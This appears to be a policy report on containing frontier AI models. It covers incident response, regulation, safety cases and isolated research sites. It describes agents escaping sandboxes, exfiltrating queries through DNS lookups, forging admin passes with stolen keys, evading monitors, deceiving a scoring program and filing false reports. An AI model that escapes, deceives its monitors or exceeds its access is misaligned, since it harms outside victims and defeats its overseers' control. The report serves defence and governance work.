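In the July attack, the agents read credentials for OpenAI's own security monitoring tool, among other secrets, on 19 July. METR's pilot review also found a way for agents to keep hundreds of their recent actions from being monitored, and two settings that could switch off monitoring for new agents. OpenAI says it has patched all the flaws that affected its production safeguards, but METR has not checked the patches.

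A laboratory can reduce the danger by running the monitor on separate machines and giving the agent no access to its code, settings or alerts. The monitor should also send a regular signal, and the model should stop if that signal is lost, just as a drone's flight ends when its termination system loses power. Engineers can also leave a fake password as a decoy where no legitimate program would use it. Any attempt to log in with it is a strong sign of trouble. OpenAI's technical report mentions plans for tripwires based on deception, but gives no design.

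A model's written reasoning may not show what the model is really trying to do, as Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) points out, citing research by Anthropic and others. Using separate machines can't fix this weakness in monitors that read the reasoning. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, said the company had designed its training to minimise the chance that models would learn to hide their intentions in their reasoning. In the July attack, the agents wrote openly in their reasoning about deceiving the scoring program. Such monitoring is therefore useful for present models, but it could stop working if training rewards a model for avoiding suspicious words, so the monitors also need to check what the model does.

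### Stopping the run and closing the way back in

After an alarm, responders should cut network access first, because this stops outgoing data and commands even before they know which agents are responsible. On 20 July OpenAI began by denying all workloads in the affected research environment outbound access. It also deleted links to the cache that supplied web pages, and blocked access to Artifactory before removing it.

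Stopping the model doesn't stop programs it has already placed on other people's computers. At Hugging Face, an agent had installed a script that checked for new instructions every five seconds. Such a script can keep running after the agent stops, and another agent can use it if that agent has the location where it checks for instructions. The victim has to find and remove the script.

Next, responders have to revoke the agents' access. In the first hours of 20 July, OpenAI's staff removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created and disabled 311 Artifactory repositories that agents had used for messages. Deleting accounts is not enough if the agents can make new ones. On 13 July, agents had stolen the key that Artifactory uses to sign administrators' digital passes. Six days later, agents running on a different model found key material and code from the earlier attacks in a part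 of Artifactory that anyone could read, and used them to forge a new pass. Responders therefore also have to replace every key an agent may have seen and invalidate any pass signed with the old keys.

Operators need to save logs and files before they wipe anything. OpenAI preserved files from an outside storage account that the agents had used, and found Hugging Face credentials among them. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials during its own investigation, which helped the companies realise that they were investigating the same attack. If OpenAI had deleted the files, it might have taken longer to identify Hugging Face as the victim.

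Finding every copy of the model took longer than stopping the tests. By 23 July, OpenAI's staff had reported that all work with the research model's family was shut down and its weights were locked away. On 29 July, ten days after the alert, they found and shut down another saved version on the company's own systems that was still receiving a little traffic. A laboratory that keeps an inventory of its weights could find every copy much faster.

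OpenAI then rebuilt the compromised cluster, including its database and storage. Agents had escaped again through the rebuilt Artifactory in early July, so responders should assume that an agent that has found one way out will look for another. They should attack the rebuilt system themselves before restarting the tests. OpenAI now plans to define in advance who may pause work, isolate systems and approve a restart.

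### Telling the victims

A victim that knows about a break-in can replace its passwords and look for programs left behind. Every day of delay gives the attackers, or anyone else who finds the stolen credentials, more time to use them.

OpenAI told Hugging Face about the connection on 20 July, the day it found the evidence. It had already contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but as a customer asking whether its own data was safe. Anthropic halted its tests on 23 July and contacted the affected organisations on 27 July. A few days is a reasonable time to confirm what happened, although a brief early warning would have taken Anthropic little effort.

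The Australian case took much longer. OpenAI learned in August that an agent had accessed a Medicare portal, but did not tell the government until 10 September, between ten days and almost six weeks later. After the July attack, OpenAI had also begun a review of past activity. By late October, the review had led it to notify more than 100 organisations of unauthorised activity by its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

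Victims are hard to identify when agents use other people's accounts and relay traffic through several services. A laboratory that doesn't yet understand the whole attack can still warn the services named in its logs. It needs a contact list and a person with authority to send the warnings, because lawyers and executives may otherwise spend days deciding what to admit.

### Training pauses from July to October

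OpenAI stopped parts of its research several times while it repaired its defences.

| Pause in 2026 | What stopped | Work required before a restart |
|---|---|---|
| Late July | Research runs in which frontier models could execute code or use tools with internet access | Case-by-case review and, for some work, further changes |
| From 7 August | Internal work with Astra that fell short of stricter security rules | A move to an environment that met the rules |
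| Two weeks, announced on 18 August | Reinforcement learning for the latest models meant for release | Stronger research environments, red-teaming and wider monitoring |
| Still in force on 18 August | The largest planned reinforcement learning run | Smaller runs to check behaviour and safeguards, and more evidence of alignment |
| 20 September to 1 October | Training and evaluation of the most capable models | Red-teaming, repairs, and better monitoring and shutdown systems |

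In its August pauses, OpenAI stopped only the Astra work that did not meet its new requirements, and it moved safety and alignment research to the secure environments first. That order makes sense if the company needs the research to decide whether the other work can restart, but safety research can also involve running a dangerous model.

The September pause was broader. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company as saying that its red-teaming agents escaped sandboxes, moved between systems and reached the live internet. The pause therefore uncovered serious weaknesses that the company might otherwise have found during a training run.

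These restart conditions list work to complete but don't set a measurable level of safety. For example, OpenAI has not published a maximum escape rate in red-teaming or a required time from an alert to a full stop. The company also decided for itself when it had done enough. Outsiders can confirm that a pause took place, but they can't tell whether the same evidence would have justified a longer one.

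In an essay published on 30 November, OpenAI said the September pause had put it at a real competitive disadvantage, and that it often makes such decisions without knowing whether other laboratories follow comparable standards. The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* reports that the essay proposes shared capability thresholds, the first of which depends mainly on whether people can still monitor the models. That is a sensible starting point because a company that can't see what a model is doing won't know when to stop it.

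### If a model cannot be recalled

A laboratory's shutdown system cannot stop a copy of a model running on somebody else's computers. To run the example model, a thief or the model itself would need about a terabyte of fast memory, which one server with eight of today's large AI chips can provide. Cloud companies could search their data centres for such a copy and shut it down, but they couldn't find one stored on an offline disk.

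In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (2025), Michael Vermeer of RAND examined three last resorts for the most extreme case, a model that has spread around the world. Governments could set off nuclear weapons high in the atmosphere to disable electronics with an electromagnetic pulse, shut down the global internet, or release specialised software to hunt the model or compete with it for computers. He found none of these dependable. The pulse would also destroy equipment that people need to survive, and a global internet shutdown would require cooperation from thousands of independent networks. Software released to hunt the model could itself get out of control.

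RAND has also published more practical advice on preparing for a loss of control, such as agreeing on warning signs, reporting channels and responsibilities. These measures are much more likely to help because they could stop an escape while the model is still on a few known machines. They also don't require a government to decide whether stopping a rogue model is worth ruining a power grid.

In RAND's tabletop exercises, participants have played senior US officials responding to a cyberattack by AI agents. Such games can reveal disagreements about who is in charge or who is behind the attack, but they can't show whether network operators would obey an order to disconnect, or how long it would take. No government has publicly reported a live rehearsal of a plan to recall an escaped model. Egypt cut off nearly all its internet connections for about five days in 2011, but it had only a few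 main providers, and a model could have copied itself abroad before the providers acted.

A laboratory can rehearse its own part at much lower cost by staging a harmless escape without warning the staff on duty, then measuring how long they take to stop the run, revoke the credentials and reach a person at the affected organisation. A drill at night or on a holiday would be a better test, since the alert of 19 July came on a Sunday.

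## Laws, standards and inspection

No American AI statute gives an official the power to end a training run over the developer's objections, a power that range safety officers have over missile flights. OpenAI decided for itself when to pause in 2026 and when to resume. The laws that apply to OpenAI mostly require it to write down its precautions, follow them and report certain failures.

### What the statutes require

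The European Union's AI Act puts its heaviest duties on general-purpose models with "systemic risk". It presumes a model is in this class if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. The provider must assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents without undue delay, and give both the model and its physical infrastructure adequate cybersecurity. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

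The Act does not define "adequate". Much of the detail is in a Code of Practice, which companies may sign as a way to show that they comply. Signatories specify which attackers their defences should withstand, and they protect the weights of unreleased models. They also guard against insiders, which under the Code include models that might copy themselves out or sabotage the work.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes how the company meets these demands. It lists encrypted weights, multi-person approval, staff screening and regular attacks by testers. It also states that models run in sandboxes with outgoing connections restricted by default. OpenAI (2026) announced the framework on 28 May. Two days earlier, the company's agents had reached the internet through Artifactory, their shared package store. The statement about sandboxes may still have been accurate, since Artifactory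 was a permitted exception to the default, but a regulator could not have learned from it that agents could reach the internet this way.

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier AI Act, took effect in January 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, and its main duties fall on developers with over $500 million in annual revenue. These developers must publish and follow a safety framework. The framework must explain how they secure unreleased weights against outsiders and their own staff, and how they manage the risks of using their models internally, including the risk that a model gets around its oversight. By default, they send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of their internal-use risk assessments every three months. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation.

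New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Its final text closely follows California's law, but it sets up a dedicated office inside the state's Department of Financial Services and allows fines of up to $3 million for repeat violations. Illinois's SB 315 adds an audit requirement from 2028, which California's law lacks.

New York's reporting deadline is 72 hours. The EU Code allows five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, which includes a model copying out its own weights. California allows 15 days, or 24 hours if someone's life is in imminent danger. If all three had covered the Hugging Face attack, and the clock had started on 20 July, when OpenAI connected the attack with its agents, the reports would have been due on 23 July, 25 July and 4 August. OpenAI told Hugging Face on 20 July and went public the next day, ahead of every deadline. The harmful delay came earlier,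 while nobody at OpenAI knew what its agents were doing, and a reporting deadline can't shorten that. A deadline would matter more in a case like the Australian one, where OpenAI waited at least ten days. Even then, the three laws require developers to report to officials, so a victim may still depend on the developer to get in touch.

### Escapes that the laws may miss

Under SB 53, stolen weights and loss of control count as critical safety incidents only if somebody dies or is injured. A separate category covers a model that deceives its developer to subvert its controls, but only if the deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. The July agents injured nobody and took no weights, and they were taking a hacking test at the time. Lawyers could argue either way about whether the agents' actions were a critical safety incident.

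In September 2026, California's *Executive Order N-9-26* asked for advice on widening the definition to include "a range of loss-of-control incidents", specifically those that frontier developers had recently reported.

European rules leave a gap for models that are never released. The AI Act exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market or goes into service. The Code's duties apply during the development of a model that its maker intends to release, but a model that stays inside the company may never trigger them. The research model behind most of the July attack was one of these internal models. OpenAI's framework similarly covers models deployed to outsiders, but covers those used internally only "in some cases".

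California's clause on internal use is therefore the most useful provision in these laws for containment. The developer must assess the risk and describe its methods, but the state sets no minimum standard for those methods.

### California's auditors and its proposed off switch

Two California laws signed on 9 September 2026 regulate auditors of AI companies. AB 1405 requires auditors who assess compliance with state law to register with the state from 2029. SB 813 creates a voluntary higher tier of state-certified auditors, called independent verification organisations. According to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*, neither law requires developers to get an audit, although an audit can reduce their liability for harm.

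Under the independence rules, auditors may not assess their own earlier work or assign anyone who had material responsibility for the subject of the audit at the audited company in the previous 12 months. Under such rules, a testing firm like Irregular could not audit a sandbox it had built.

The September order brought the timetable forward. State officials now have until 1 May 2027 to publish the criteria for verification organisations. The order also asked whether California should place verifiers permanently inside the laboratories and require a "kill switch" that the verifiers would test.

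The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) summarises recommendations that the state set baseline standards and require independent testing at every stage from training to deployment. Under these proposals, the state could also order an immediate shutdown in an emergency and cap the use of AI to design its successors. The recommendations are not binding unless the legislature passes them.

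A power to order a shutdown would help most if a company knew of a danger but hesitated to act. It would have done little in July, because neither officials nor the company itself knew whose agents were inside Hugging Face. Testing during training is the more valuable part of the proposal, because an inspector who tried to reach the internet from inside a sandbox could have found the open connections that led to Anthropic's incidents before any model used them.

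### Washington's accord and its October warning

The federal government relies on voluntary cooperation from AI laboratories. In June 2026 President Trump signed an order that lets national security agencies examine the most cyber-capable models before release. Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) reports that the review is voluntary and that the government has no authority under it to approve or block a launch. DiMolfetta's *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (2026) reports that a national security memorandum from the same month directs agencies to guard frontier models and their data centres against foreign adversaries. Because such a memorandum instructs agencies, it affects private laboratories mainly through contracts and offers of help.

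On 29 September, executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's term for AI). Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes a single page of voluntary commitments that apply during both training and deployment. The companies promise controls to keep models from hacking or gaining unintended access to other systems, an internal team to check that the controls work, an outside auditor, and a board committee to read the audits and ensure that problems are fixed. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) finds no formal enforcement mechanism, though Trump called the accord "morally binding".

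The accord covers training, which is an improvement on a promise that applies only from release. But the companies write the minimum standards and hire the auditor, so a company could pass an audit against a weak standard. According to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, the signatories have since agreed to have the internal teams and auditors in place by 31 December 2026 and the minimum standards by 31 January 2027, so the accord can't be judged by its results before then.

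Sanger (2026), in *Trump's AI safety pact revives Biden-era model*, compares the pact with the voluntary pledges that many of the same firms made to President Biden in 2023. Ben Buchanan, who helped write those pledges, told Sanger that the Biden administration knew they would not be enough and followed them with an executive order, which Trump later overturned. The testing institute that the order created is now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and Sanger calls it a bit player in the present debate.

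The administration's tone hardened in October after another case at Anthropic. One of the company's test models had submitted visa applications through a public form on the State Department's website, one in May and 19 in August. RMF24's *Incydent z AI. Model wysyłał fałszywe wnioski wizowe i zgłosił fikcyjne zabójstwo* reports that a model also sent a false report of a killing to the Philadelphia police. The State Department processed none of the applications, and Anthropic said that the activity had stopped. These were escapes by the definition used for the summer's cases, although using a public form required no break-in.

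The White House's new Super Intelligence Force, a task force chaired by the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, responded by warning the whole industry that companies had to report such incidents at once and repair the damage. It called this a national security duty rather than an option. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, quotes its leaders saying that delayed notification and inadequate corrective action "will not be tolerated". Gold (2026), in *Trump AI directive sparks questions*, describes the move as a rare attempt by this administration to exert more power over AI companies.

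The statement's legal force is doubtful. UA.News' *US requires AI companies to report incidents* notes that the statement includes no way to monitor compliance and no penalty. A task force can't create a legal duty by announcing one; that takes an act of Congress or an agency using its existing powers. Companies may still comply, because the same government buys their products and can investigate them. The task force discussed no new laws or rules at its first official meeting on 15 October, though one of its vice chairs is to build a system for laboratories to give early warning of breaches. The task force has 120 days, until mid-February 2027, to settle on an approach.

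### Standards that could become binding

Guo and Tomlinson's draft on data-centre security, CAISI's security framework for data centres and RAND's standard for SL3 are voluntary for private companies. The SL5 Task Force's draft has no legal force either.

Government purchasing can make a voluntary standard compulsory. The law firm Wiley Rein, in *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026), gives the example of SP 800-53, NIST's general catalogue of security controls, which began as guidance but which federal contractors must now implement. The same could happen to the new draft, probably with more of the burden on the data centre's operator than on its tenants or the model's owner. For a laboratory that sells to the government, binding rules may come sooner this way than through Congress. They wouldn't cover a laboratory with no federal contracts, and they might not cover an internal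 research cluster, because contract rules usually protect the government's own work.

### What the companies require of themselves

Company rules are more specific than the laws about when a model is too dangerous for ordinary precautions. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* bars the release of a model that reaches the "High" threshold until safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk. It also requires safeguards during development, but only for models that reach the "Critical" threshold. A group of OpenAI's leaders recommends the safeguards, senior management accepts or rejects the recommendations, and a board committee oversees the decisions.

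Astra was the first model that OpenAI placed at Critical, in September 2026, so the rule on development did not yet apply to the models that attacked Hugging Face. Those models were dangerous while OpenAI was testing them, a stage for which the framework required much less. A threshold based on capability also can't account for an open network connection, which can make a less capable model a threat to outsiders.

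OpenAI's separate governance framework has three tiers for loss of control. The second describes a model that can find and exploit gaps in monitoring if it has an incentive. This is close to what the agents did in July. But OpenAI calls most of these tiers exploratory, so it is unclear what the company would have to do if a model reached one.

Anthropic once promised in its Responsible Scaling Policy to pause development whenever its safeguards fell short. Version 3.0, in force since 24 February 2026, dropped that promise. Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors, and the policy relies instead on published safety roadmaps and risk reports. The change is reasonable in that a pause by one company may let a less careful one take the lead, but it also leaves outsiders with less to hold Anthropic to. In July Anthropic still halted its cyber tests on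 the day it began its review, though no rule forced it to.

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework bases its security recommendations on RAND's scale. The September 2025 version recommends higher security levels for models that could accelerate or automate AI research than for those that could help with cyberattacks. It also calls for a safety case before releasing a model that reaches one of its thresholds, and before large-scale internal use of a model that could greatly speed up AI research. Including internal use is better than requiring a safety case only before release, but the model has already been trained by either point.

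| Rule | During training or internal use | At release | After a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code | Security and risk assessment for models bound for the market | Report on the model's risks and safeguards | Fine of up to 3% of turnover or €15 million |
| California's SB 53 | Published plan for securing weights and managing internal use | Public transparency report | Up to $1 million per violation |
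| White House accord | Controls on access to outside systems | The same controls | No formal penalty |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | Safeguards from Critical | Safeguards from High | The company decides |
| Google DeepMind's framework | Safety case for some large-scale internal use | Safety case at set thresholds | The company decides |

### Safety cases and resident evaluators

A safety case breaks a general assurance into claims that a reviewer can challenge one at a time. For a training run, the main claim might be that no agent will affect an outside system. Three claims could support it: that the agents have no usable route to the internet, that monitors will notice an attempt, and that staff can stop the run before any harm follows. Each needs evidence, such as red-teaming results for the first and timed drills for the third. OpenAI detected the escape of 20 September much faster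 than it stopped it. If the company had combined the second and third claims, good evidence of detection would have hidden a failure to stop the run in time.

British offshore oil operators have had to write safety cases since the 1990s, after an explosion on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988. An operator submits the case to a regulator and can't run the installation until the regulator accepts it, whereas OpenAI both writes and accepts its own safety cases.

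A safety case can be wrong even when an outsider has read it. In 2006 a British Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. The Ministry of Defence had worked with two large contractors on the aircraft's safety case. The official review found the safety case full of errors and blamed a widespread assumption that a type of aircraft with 30 years of service had to be safe anyway. An AI laboratory could make the same assumption about its systems after a few hundred training runs without incident, particularly with a release date approaching.

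Outside evaluators working inside AI companies could catch some of this. In his 12 September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to admitting such evaluators, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. According to Sanger, the signatories of the White House accord made a similar promise, and their resident experts would be free to blow the whistle on problems.

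Sanger traces the idea to the inspectors of the International Atomic Energy Agency. The agency selects its inspectors, although a state can object to an individual, and they report to a board that can refer a case to the UN Security Council. An evaluator invited by a company is in a much weaker position. The company can end the invitation, and a warning is useful only if somebody with authority has to respond to it.

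METR's pilot review at OpenAI found serious gaps in the company's monitoring, but OpenAI set the limits of METR's later investigation of the July attack. This experience suggests that companies should let evaluators in but should not set the terms of their work. California's proposal for state-certified verifiers inside the laboratories would solve part of the problem if the state also protected their access and received their reports.

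### Investigations after the fact

Regulators can punish a company under existing law even where no AI statute applies. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has opened an investigation into several leading AI companies for possible unfair or deceptive practices. Baker Botts expects the agency to compel documents and testimony from executives. The FTC has long treated a broken privacy policy as a deceptive claim, and it could make the same argument about a company that breaks its published safety framework. It would have to show that the claim was likely to mislead customers about something that mattered to them. If the argument succeeded, voluntary promises would carry some legal weight, and companies might promise less in response.

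The Department of Justice announced its own task force on 5 November. National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* explains that the task force will coordinate criminal and civil cases and write guidance on prosecuting unlawful conduct involving AI. Its stated concerns are mainly people who misuse AI, such as foreign agents and fraudsters. Prosecutors usually have to prove what a person intended or knew, which is difficult if an AI agent broke into a computer that no employee had told it to attack.

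California's attorney general, who sued OpenAI in November, has gone furthest. A trial could force the release of documents that no voluntary report would include. The case could also take years, during which OpenAI's lawyers would have strong reason to discourage detailed accounts like the one the company published in August.

### Rules for machines

The range safety officer is independent of the programme that owns the vehicle because the officer answers to the range's commander, and the programme can't fly without the range. A commander can accept an unusual risk but must put their name to the decision. No AI laboratory has an equivalent, because the company owns both the test and the place where it happens.

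Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 governs autonomy in American weapons. The 2023 version requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Developers must test each weapon under realistic conditions, including against an adversary who adapts. The weapon must keep its attacks within the time and area set by the commander, and stop or request input from the operator if it can't. Most weapons that select and engage targets by themselves need approval from senior officials twice, before formal development and again before they enter service. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the reviews if the military need is urgent.

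The first of these reviews has no counterpart in the AI statutes. It comes before the developer has spent most of the money, when refusing permission is still fairly easy. The directive also requires new testing after significant changes, which suits learned models. It doesn't set cleared areas or stopping distances for a trial, so a prototype on a range needs approval both under the directive and from the range.

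Trump's June memorandum gave the defense secretary 90 days, until around the start of September, to update the directive, according to the Miami Herald. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026) says that fielded systems should be robust, steerable and controllable. The memorandum also limits anyone's ability to disable or degrade an AI system that troops depend on. That would conflict with a supplier-controlled kill switch, so any law requiring one for frontier models would probably have to treat military copies separately.

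The EU's Machinery Regulation applies from January 2027. It requires autonomous mobile machines to have a supervisory function that lets a person stop them remotely. If a machine's safety function uses machine-learning software that can change its own behaviour, an outside body must assess the machine before sale, whereas makers of most other machinery can certify their own products. The regulation excludes weapons, as well as machinery built specially for research and meant for temporary use in a laboratory. European law therefore regulates experimental robots less than finished ones, as it does with AI models. A site still has duties to its workers and neighbours under general safety law.

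### What high-containment biology can teach

Biologists have worked for decades with pathogens that can escape, multiply and harm people outside the laboratory. American laboratories sort their work into four biosafety levels. At level 1, staff handle harmless microbes on an open bench. At level 4, they study viruses such as Ebola, using sealed cabinets or wearing air-supplied suits. Filters clean the outgoing air, and everyone showers before leaving.

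The manual that defines these levels is advisory, but federal law covers the most dangerous organisms. A laboratory must register before possessing a listed agent. The FBI checks the people who will have access, and inspectors visit the building. The laboratory must report any theft, loss or release immediately, even if nobody falls ill. Violations can lead to fines or prison.

The system failed in August 2007, when foot-and-mouth disease infected farms near Pirbright in southern England, where a government-funded institute and a vaccine company worked with the virus on one site. Investigators concluded that it had probably leaked from old drains that both organisations used. A disagreement over who should pay had delayed repairs. The ministry that licensed and inspected the site was also one of the institute's main funders, and a later review recommended giving the job to the independent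 workplace safety regulator. Like the drains, Artifactory was a shared service that everybody relied on but that wasn't guarded well enough.

Of the biosafety rules, mandatory reporting carries over best to AI. A biologist who drops a vial of a listed agent outside its cabinet may have to report it even if it causes no harm, so regulators hear about many small failures before a large one. SB 53 requires a report in most cases only after an injury. A rule that required a report whenever a model acted outside its set boundary would be easy to write and fairly cheap to obey, and it would give regulators the failure rates that nobody can calculate from voluntary disclosures. Independent inspection also carries over, but inspectors have to test a sandbox by attacking it, which is harder than reading an air-pressure gauge in a biology lab. They also have to come back often because engineers change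 the configuration every week.

Licensing is harder to transfer to AI. A list of dangerous pathogens works because doctors have seen what each one does to people. A developer doesn't know what a new model can do until it has trained and tested the model, and the July escapes happened during that stage. Companies also have no agreed measure of the hazard. OpenAI's Critical threshold and Google DeepMind's thresholds use different tests, and each company judges its own models.

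Legislators have used computing power as a substitute for ability because anybody can count it before training starts, but it becomes less accurate as training methods improve. If better methods keep halving the computing power needed for a given ability about every eight months, as they have in the past, a model that takes 10²⁶ calculations to train today would take about 1.25 × 10²⁵ in two years. Its abilities would be the same, but it would be far below California's limit and only just above Europe's.

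Viruses and model weights can both be copied, but a thief has to carry a virus sample out and keep it alive. Weights can be copied over a network in minutes while the original stays in place, so an inspector who counts the files will find nothing missing. Licensing a laboratory also doesn't control copies that have already left. For models, inspectors would have to spend less time on the inventory and more on the building's external connections, including those that staff consider harmless.

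## The case for and against moving AI research to isolated sites

A laboratory with few outside connections has less for an inspector to check and fewer ways for a model to get out. Several writers have therefore proposed moving the most advanced AI research to dedicated sites. Some want one laboratory for the whole world, while others want a national programme. The US government has offered its own land for private data centres, which puts the buildings in guarded places but doesn't isolate the research inside them.

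### One laboratory for the world

Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, call for a single laboratory with a worldwide monopoly on advanced AI. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that matches or outperforms people at most tasks.) They suggest banning any outside training run that uses more than 10²⁴ calculations. That limit is a tenth of the EU's threshold for its strictest rules and a hundredth of California's. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had already used about 20 times that many calculations to train GPT-4.

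MAGIC would start with models of about GPT-4's ability and try to rebuild them so that people could understand and prove their limits. It would train stronger models only if that worked. Its sensitive systems would sit behind an air gap in a politically neutral place such as Singapore. Scientists would work in separate compartments, undergo background and lifestyle checks, promise not to do similar work after leaving, and face prison for leaking secrets. A treaty would govern the laboratory, and all member states would share the benefits, but not all would see the research. *Taking control* (2023), a related proposal, adds regular vulnerability testing.

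Most of the enforcement would happen far from the laboratory. Cloud companies would refuse oversized training jobs, and member states would track advanced chips and deny them to countries that did not join. Without these measures, the site would contain its own models while developers elsewhere continued as before. Hausenloy and colleagues do not try to show that governments could agree to any of this.

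*A Narrow Path*, published in 2024 by the campaign group ControlAI, proposes a similar laboratory as part of a larger treaty system. Governments would prohibit superintelligence for 20 years, and an international commission would oversee limits on computing power. The laboratory, called GUARD (Global Unit for AI Research and Development), would bring together researchers from the member states.

### A national programme

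In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, made a "Manhattan Project-like" programme to acquire AGI its top recommendation, as The Washington Times (2024) reported. The commission wanted multiyear government contracts for AI, cloud and data centre companies. It also wanted the Pentagon to give the project priority with suppliers, according to MeriTalk. The commission's aim was to beat China, and although it compared the programme to the wartime atomic bomb project, it didn't call for a closed site or an isolated network.

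In his 2024 essays *Situational Awareness*, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner predicted that the US government would take charge of AGI development by 2027 or 2028, probably through a partnership with the leading companies. A core team of a few hundred researchers would move to a secure location, and the models would run on air-gapped clusters. He presented this partly as a forecast and partly as the only way he could see to keep the technology from China.

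The closest official programme so far is the Genesis Mission, which President Trump launched in November 2025 with an order comparing it to the Manhattan Project in urgency and ambition. It uses the Energy Department's supercomputers and data to build a shared AI platform for scientists. This gives more people access to government resources, which is nearly the opposite of isolating research.

### Private data centres on federal land

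Executive Order 14318, of July 2025, speeds up permits for large data centres and directs federal agencies to offer land for them. The day after the order was issued, the Energy Department named four sites, all with a nuclear history: Idaho National Laboratory, the Oak Ridge Reservation in Tennessee, the Paducah uranium enrichment plant in Kentucky and the Savannah River Site in South Carolina. Oak Ridge includes Y-12, where the three peace activists reached the uranium storehouse in 2012.

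These places have empty land and experience with guards, but the order leaves networks and staff vetting to the companies. It also revoked an order by President Biden that set security standards for data centres on federal land. The government thus gave up an easy way to require isolation, since a landlord can write conditions into a lease without a new law. The department had earlier targeted operation by the end of 2027, so a half-built campus in late 2026 would still be on schedule.

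| Proposal | Who would work there | What it would cut off | Who would govern | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAGIC | Vetted scientists from member states | The site's sensitive systems, and all large training runs elsewhere | Treaty members | No treaty and no site |
| GUARD | Researchers pooled by member states | Work beyond the treaty's limits | Treaty bodies | No treaty and no site |
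| The commission's programme | Company staff under contract | Nothing specified | The US government, as customer | Leading laboratories still private |
| Aschenbrenner's project | A few hundred cleared researchers | Clusters and the core research team | The US government, with companies | Leading laboratories still private |
| Federal land | The companies' ordinary staff | Nothing required | Companies, as tenants | Four Energy Department sites chosen |

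### Why a dedicated site would help

The escape of an OpenAI model on 20 September shows the value of having fewer routes out. The company had blocked the model's direct requests to search engines but had not filtered requests to the domain name system (DNS), which finds the numerical address behind a web name. Clubic reports that the model hid its questions in the names it looked up and got a chatbot's answers back the same way. On a network with no outside connection, those look-ups would not have reached the chatbot, even if no engineer had thought to filter DNS.

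A dedicated site would also give inspectors something stable to inspect. In a September post summarised by Infocom, an anonymous OpenAI security engineer wrote that thousands of researchers build, change and test the company's training environments. The outer boundary of a closed site changes much less often, and an inspector can trace every cable that crosses it.

A smaller group is easier to vet because investigators can interview the friends and former colleagues of a few hundred people far more thoroughly than those of several thousand. But the engineer's description suggests that Aschenbrenner's few hundred would struggle to do all the work unless AI models took over much of it.

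The most urgent argument for moving to isolated sites is about timing. The slowest parts of SL5 take years to arrange, and Thiergart and colleagues report that OpenAI expects to have automated researchers by 2028. So a laboratory that waits for proof that it needs an isolated site will probably get one too late.

A company can build the site early and leave the strictest rules switched off. This pays if:

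extra cost of building early < chance of needing it × loss from not having it

Suppose shielding and separate networks add $1 billion to the cost of a campus, and the company thinks there is a one-in-five chance that it will need them. Building them early is worthwhile if not having them when needed would cost more than $5 billion. These figures are invented, but a stolen frontier model or a year's halt in training could plausibly cost a large laboratory that much. The company would bear only part of the harm from an escape, so it will tend to build less protection than the public would want.

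### What isolation would cost

The best-known objection came from Steven Adler, who told Fortune that an air gap would force research teams to move to the data centres, in Iowa or elsewhere. He doubted that the added security would justify the move for a company acting alone.

Adler calls the July attack a "warning shot" in Gold's *What went wrong*. In the same article, Jessica Ji of Georgetown University suggests that companies might have to fly engineers to a data centre to plug into its network. She was talking about tests of risky models, for which a few people could travel for a few weeks. Moving a whole research staff would demand much more of them, and many could find another job in San Francisco within days.

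Some proposals would let researchers stay where they are. The SL5 draft would let them work from a city office that met the same rules as the data centre. Hausenloy and colleagues also think relocation is unnecessary, and would accept a network of fewer than ten laboratories. Leaving researchers in place saves money but reduces isolation, because every office needs a link to the data centre that a capable state might break into.

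A better answer to Adler's point about acting alone is a rule that slows every company equally, so that none falls behind another. If isolation slows only one company's research by 20%, a rival working at full speed gains about ten weeks on it every year. Justin Cappos, a computer scientist at New York University, told Gold that companies have a strong incentive to avoid security controls that their competitors don't have, which supports a common rule more than it supports leaving the networks open. But a national rule wouldn't bind foreign rivals, so MAGIC needs a treaty.

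The size of the site is another drawback. If the cap on outgoing data rules out training across several sites, a laboratory needs enough electricity for training at a single site. Few places could soon supply even a third of the 9 gigawatts planned for OpenAI's seven Stargate sites.

This objection applies more strongly to a Manhattan-style programme than to MAGIC. A Manhattan-style programme is meant to win a race, so it would want as much computing power as it could get. MAGIC could have worked with less because it would have capped everyone else's training. MAGIC's plan, which has the stricter isolation, is therefore technically easier to carry out, though politically much harder.

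### Who controls the site, and who can see inside

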